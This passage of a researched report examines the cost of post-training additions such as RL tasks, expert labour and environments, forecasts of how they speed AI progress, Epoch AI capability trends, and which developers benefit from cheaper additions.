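Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, each with an instruction and a grader, and often an environment to attempt them in, such as a copy of a software project or a simulated spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, R1's $294,000 would buy about 150 to 1,500 tasks. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

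Developers can avoid much of this cost for programming by taking tasks from public code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel. Buying that many would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million, compared with $5.3 million for pre-training V3. They describe how one public collection, SWE-rebench, automates the work:

1. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes and filters them, for instance keeping only accepted changes that come with tests.
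2. A language model writes instructions for installing each project.
3. A program runs the tests before and after the change, and keeps the task only if the change makes failing tests pass and breaks nothing else.

Only 21,336 tasks survive, fewer than one in 20.

Whether $2,000 is a lot for a task depends on how much compute a developer spends on it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per round, or $2,400 for five rounds, the figure that Barber and Denain cite. Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, and it projected the 500,000 tokens from about 100,000. With 100,000 tokens per attempt and the 16 attempts that R1-Zero made, five rounds would cost $120. Even the cheapest task in the interviewees' range would then cost more than the compute.

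Evaluation also adds to the cost, though seldom as much. Evaluating one agent on Brilliantov and colleagues' main benchmark takes 5,400 GPU-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek used to create R1's fine-tuning data.

Staff costs are large even at companies with small budgets. Using the same stock-market documents, Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff therefore cost 34% as much as R&D compute at MiniMax and 39% as much at Z.ai, although the staff figures include people who do no research. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that compute accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, leaving 42% for staff and everything else.

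Much of the labour behind post-training is outside these payrolls. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training tasks. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of base models. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. That is roughly $410 million in six months.

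### Which omitted costs fall with more compute

More compute lowers the cost of work that models can do themselves, such as writing candidate solutions, drafting grading criteria and creating new tasks. In the SWE-smith method, for example, a model plants bugs in working software, and a program keeps each bug that breaks at least one test. The supply of such tasks then depends mainly on inference, which has become much cheaper at a fixed level of performance. Coding agents can also take over some of the work of running experiments. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Using agents this way moves some of the cost of research from salaries to compute, and the total may still rise.

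Cheaper chips lower the price of a given experiment, but developers can use the saving to run more or larger ones. Anthropic's spending on compute for all purposes rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The surest way to spend less on experiments is to learn from another developer's results, which takes little compute.

Expert labour has not become cheaper in the same way. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) claims that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He runs Mercor, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) adds that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries. This is weak evidence that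 models are replacing experts, because the salary figure appears to exclude contractors, who do most of the expert work. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easy enough to hire but had more trouble managing them and checking their work.

A better base can even make tasks more expensive to supply. Because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always solves, interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A stronger base reaches that point sooner, so the developer needs harder tasks, and the most complex software tasks can cost $20,000 each. Environments last longer than tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy copies of websites once and reuse them to train later models, which spreads the cost over several additions.

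For laboratory science, the main obstacle is the price of each attempt. A single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Kourabi and Patel, and can take hours or days. If a model needed 64 attempts at one question and each required a $1,000 experiment, the experiments would cost $64,000. The compute for 64 attempts at a long coding task costs $480, even under Mechanize's assumptions.

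## What cheaper additions imply for the pace of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress often start from the growth of pre-training compute. If developers can add abilities for a small fraction of that compute, such forecasts may be too slow. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Additions make models much more capable.
2. They take little compute compared with a new base model.
3. Larger base models make additions cheaper or more effective.
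4. New additions keep arriving and build on earlier ones.
5. Capability will therefore rise faster than the growth of pre-training compute suggests.

The cases support the first three premises only in part. Large gains are well documented mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. R1 took little compute compared with its base model, but Composer 2.5 took several times as much as its base. Larger bases help with fine-tuning on code and with reasoning, but nobody has tested whether they help coding agents. The fourth premise has the weakest evidence and often goes unstated, though any forecast that runs for several years depends on it.

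### The SaferAI forecast

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly a model becomes more capable after release as people find better ways to use and fine-tune it. They wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI's work on assessing the risks of AI models. Gains after release matter most for models that developers release openly or that someone steals, because the developer can no longer control what others add.

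They took most of their compute-equivalent gains from Davidson and colleagues' survey, added some newer techniques, and sorted everything into five groups. They then made three adjustments:

1. They reduced each gain to a guess at its value on an "average task". WebGPT's gain of about 20 on answering questions became 8, because they counted it as helping with two kinds of task out of five.
2. They discounted techniques that overlap. Toolformer's gain of 7 added a factor of only 1.8 to that of earlier tools, because they raised it to the power 0.3.
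3. They combined the five group totals, from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The constant M sets how fully the groups' gains combine, from 0, where only the largest group counts, to 1, where the gains multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6. By October 2023, their group totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for ways of choosing among several answers, 45 for prompts, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula gives a total gain of about 45,000, compared with almost 900 million if the gains multiplied in full.

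The central estimate is that the total grew about tenfold a year. The rate is fourfold if M is 0.3 and fortyfold if M is 0.8. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, so the central estimate would mean that additions contributed more to progress than training compute did.

Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the figure too seriously, with good reason. Their total of 45,000 is larger than the roughly 10,000-fold difference in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, yet they doubt that any set of additions could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They also did not hold inference compute constant. Their definition allows up to 100 times the normal amount, and two of the techniques they count, verification and the LATS scaffold, exceed that limit, using about 200 and 160 times.

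They found almost no experiments on how additions combine. In one experiment, on questions that require facts from several documents, LATS had a gain of about 400 and ReAct, a simpler scaffold, had a gain of about 4. Their combined gain was about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two separate gains. Hu and colleagues' later tests on programming suggested the opposite.

The forecast also assumes that larger base models benefit as much as smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues mention a possible counterexample, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. Their main conclusion is that the data are insufficient, and they recommend forecasting benchmark scores directly instead of converting them into compute.

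### How much post-training can get out of a base model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, worked directly with scores. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed, which serves as a practical upper limit:

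limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × z)

Here z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set where the rise occurs and how steep it is.

The table shows the limits at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. To test whether these limits hold over time, the researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The first period ended in June 2024, and the later ones each covered three months, through March 2025.

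| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% | less so in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | no, it kept rising |
| MUSR | reasoning over long stories | 53.5% | yes |
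| GPQA | hard science questions | 42.4% | yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the old limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A drift of about a point each quarter could pass this test and still add up over time, so the researchers also checked models released up to March 2026. They found that the old limits still held for the best of these models, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

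For most of these tasks, two years of new post-training methods did not noticeably raise the scores developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training. Before post-training, base models already scored close to this limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training could therefore add much more.

The mathematics limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute, which supports the premise that additions work better on larger base models. But the study counts only pre-training compute, so it can't distinguish better post-training methods from more post-training compute. It also can't isolate the effect of any one method, because it compares models that many developers built in different ways.

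Small models have nevertheless caught up in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on scores rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer pre-training may explain part of both increases. Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion takes 15 times as much compute.

### Why a cheap start gives a temporary acceleration

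Even if an addition brings large gains for little compute, it may speed up progress only for a while. Suppose a developer spends 95 units of compute on pre-training and 5 on post-training, then repeatedly increases post-training compute tenfold while leaving pre-training unchanged.

| Step | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 5 | 100 | |
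| First tenfold increase | 95 | 50 | 145 | 1.45 times |
| Second tenfold increase | 95 | 500 | 595 | 4.1 times |
| Third tenfold increase | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 | 8.6 times |

OpenAI's chart for o1 suggests that every tenfold increase brings a similar improvement. If so, the developer gets the first improvement by using 45% more compute, but has to multiply its whole compute budget to get the next.

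Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase the post-training compute of reasoning models tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing only fivefold a year. If a developer's total compute budget also grows fivefold a year, post-training can keep up the faster pace for about five months if it starts at 5% of the budget, or about ten months if it starts at 1%. After that, it can grow no faster than the budget.

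The acceleration can last longer if developers find another addition that starts with a small share of compute. Prompting techniques came before reasoning training, and another addition may follow it, but growth in compute does not guarantee that developers will find one.

### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and what came after

Epoch AI used this argument to explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute raises the total by about 2%, while tripling pre-training compute nearly triples it. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

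Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. The estimate is based on limited data, varies between benchmarks, and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

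OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments to do so, and was under pressure from competition to release something soon.

The scores fit this account. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150. Training compute did not reliably predict how other models ranked either. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and scored 146.9. Both estimates are uncertain, and the one for Grok 4 assumes that RL used 10% to 100% as much compute as pre-training.

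Epoch AI also predicted in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the highest of any model. Progress had not slowed, but the score can't confirm the prediction because it doesn't measure how much compute OpenAI used. Cursor is a more direct example of a developer moving from additional training to a larger model. Once additional training made up 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, Cursor turned to a much larger model trained from scratch.

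### Did capabilities accelerate?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the top score on the index from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit is two straight lines that meet in April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or about 1.9 times as fast. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, and the 90% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

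In a later analysis of data up to September 2026, Epoch AI separates reasoning models from the rest. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models up to February 2025. The two trend lines are almost 5 points apart on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

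The rate in 2026 is close to this trend. The top score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, within a point of the trend line. The index therefore sped up once, around 2024, and has risen at a steady pace since, without the slowdown that would follow if developers had exhausted a temporary advantage.

Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the increase. The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share the same base model. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. Adding reasoning thus raised the score by about as much as a year of earlier progress had, using 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training.

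The timing alone does not show what caused the change of pace. The 90% interval for when it happened runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models appeared. The method may explain part of this mismatch, because it requires the trend lines before and after the change to meet. A sudden jump in September 2024 would therefore show up as a bend several months earlier.

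Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that within a few months, developers increased RL, trained models to write out their reasoning and began to use more compute on each answer. These changes overlapped too closely for a trend line to separate their effects. If Ord is right that most of the benefit comes from longer answers, much of the acceleration came from spending more to run the models, at least at first.

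The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth showed no change of pace. This was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers may not have trained models for such conditions, which could explain the result, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

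*General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Models' abilities may therefore be growing at an increasing or decreasing rate even if the index rises by a constant 14 points a year.

AI systems may also be speeding up research, which would quicken progress regardless of what additions cost. According to Globaia, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but acknowledged that the public has to rely heavily on its judgement.

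### Data and environments as the limit

The forecasting argument assumes that compute determines the pace of AI progress. One objection is that RL needs suitable tasks and environments, which developers cannot produce as fast as they can buy chips. Epoch AI suggests that the time needed to build environments probably keeps post-training compute from growing even faster than tenfold every four months.

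Developers can put only a limited amount of additional compute into the tasks they already have. If the 25 repetitions that worked in Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiments also work elsewhere, a fixed collection of tasks supports about a 25-fold increase in compute. A developer whose compute grows tenfold every four months would reach that increase in less than six months.

Longer tasks raise the limit because each attempt uses more tokens. Creating programming tasks automatically also raises it. The supply of tasks that experts have to write and grade grows more slowly. Mercor's revenue rose 70% in a year, which is fast for a company but far slower than a tenfold rise in four months.

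The objection is therefore strongest for fields such as medicine, law and laboratory science. It also helps explain why Epoch AI found the acceleration in mathematics and programming, where checking is automatic and tasks are plentiful. Cheaper compute would speed up progress in the other fields only if developers found cheaper ways to produce tasks and judge answers.

### Who gains from cheaper additions

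Pilz and colleagues expect older capabilities to spread to more developers (the access effect) while the largest investors discover new ones first and stay ahead (the performance effect).

Downloadable models let even more people add capabilities. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) points out that groups can also divide the work of fine-tuning them. One group can teach a model a language, another can teach a copy of it a task, and combining the two can produce a model that does the task in that language. This helps speakers of languages that large companies neglect. It could also help someone adapt a future model for a chemical attack, and developers cannot withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them.

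The index shows both effects. All 13 reasoning models that set a new record up to June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after the leaders had passed that level. But The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

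A lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so improving them further adds little value. But in direct competition, such as trading, even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

Large developers have another advantage, because they can use one trained model for any number of customers. Epoch AI argues that this produces increasing returns, meaning that twice the compute yields more than twice the output. Write T for training compute and I for inference compute. Two assumptions lead to the result:

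1. With the same model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies.
2. Developers can trade training against inference. If they multiply training compute by x, they need only 1 ÷ x^c as much inference compute for the same output.

Together these give

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with much uncertainty. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for inference. If c is 1, doubling either amount doubles the company's output, and doubling both quadruples it for twice the compute. The range that Ord cites for the same trade-off would put c between about 1 and 2, in which case doubling both would multiply output by roughly four to eight.

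The compute used to add a capability works like training compute in this formula, because the developer spends it once and every later answer benefits. A company that answers ten times as many questions as a competitor can therefore justify a much larger RL run.

The increasing returns have limits. Methods for trading off training compute against inference compute usually work over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase if the ratio of training to inference compute stays within fixed bounds, but only until more training stops improving the model at the task. Producing more answers also lowers their price, so four times as many answers may bring in much less than four times the revenue.
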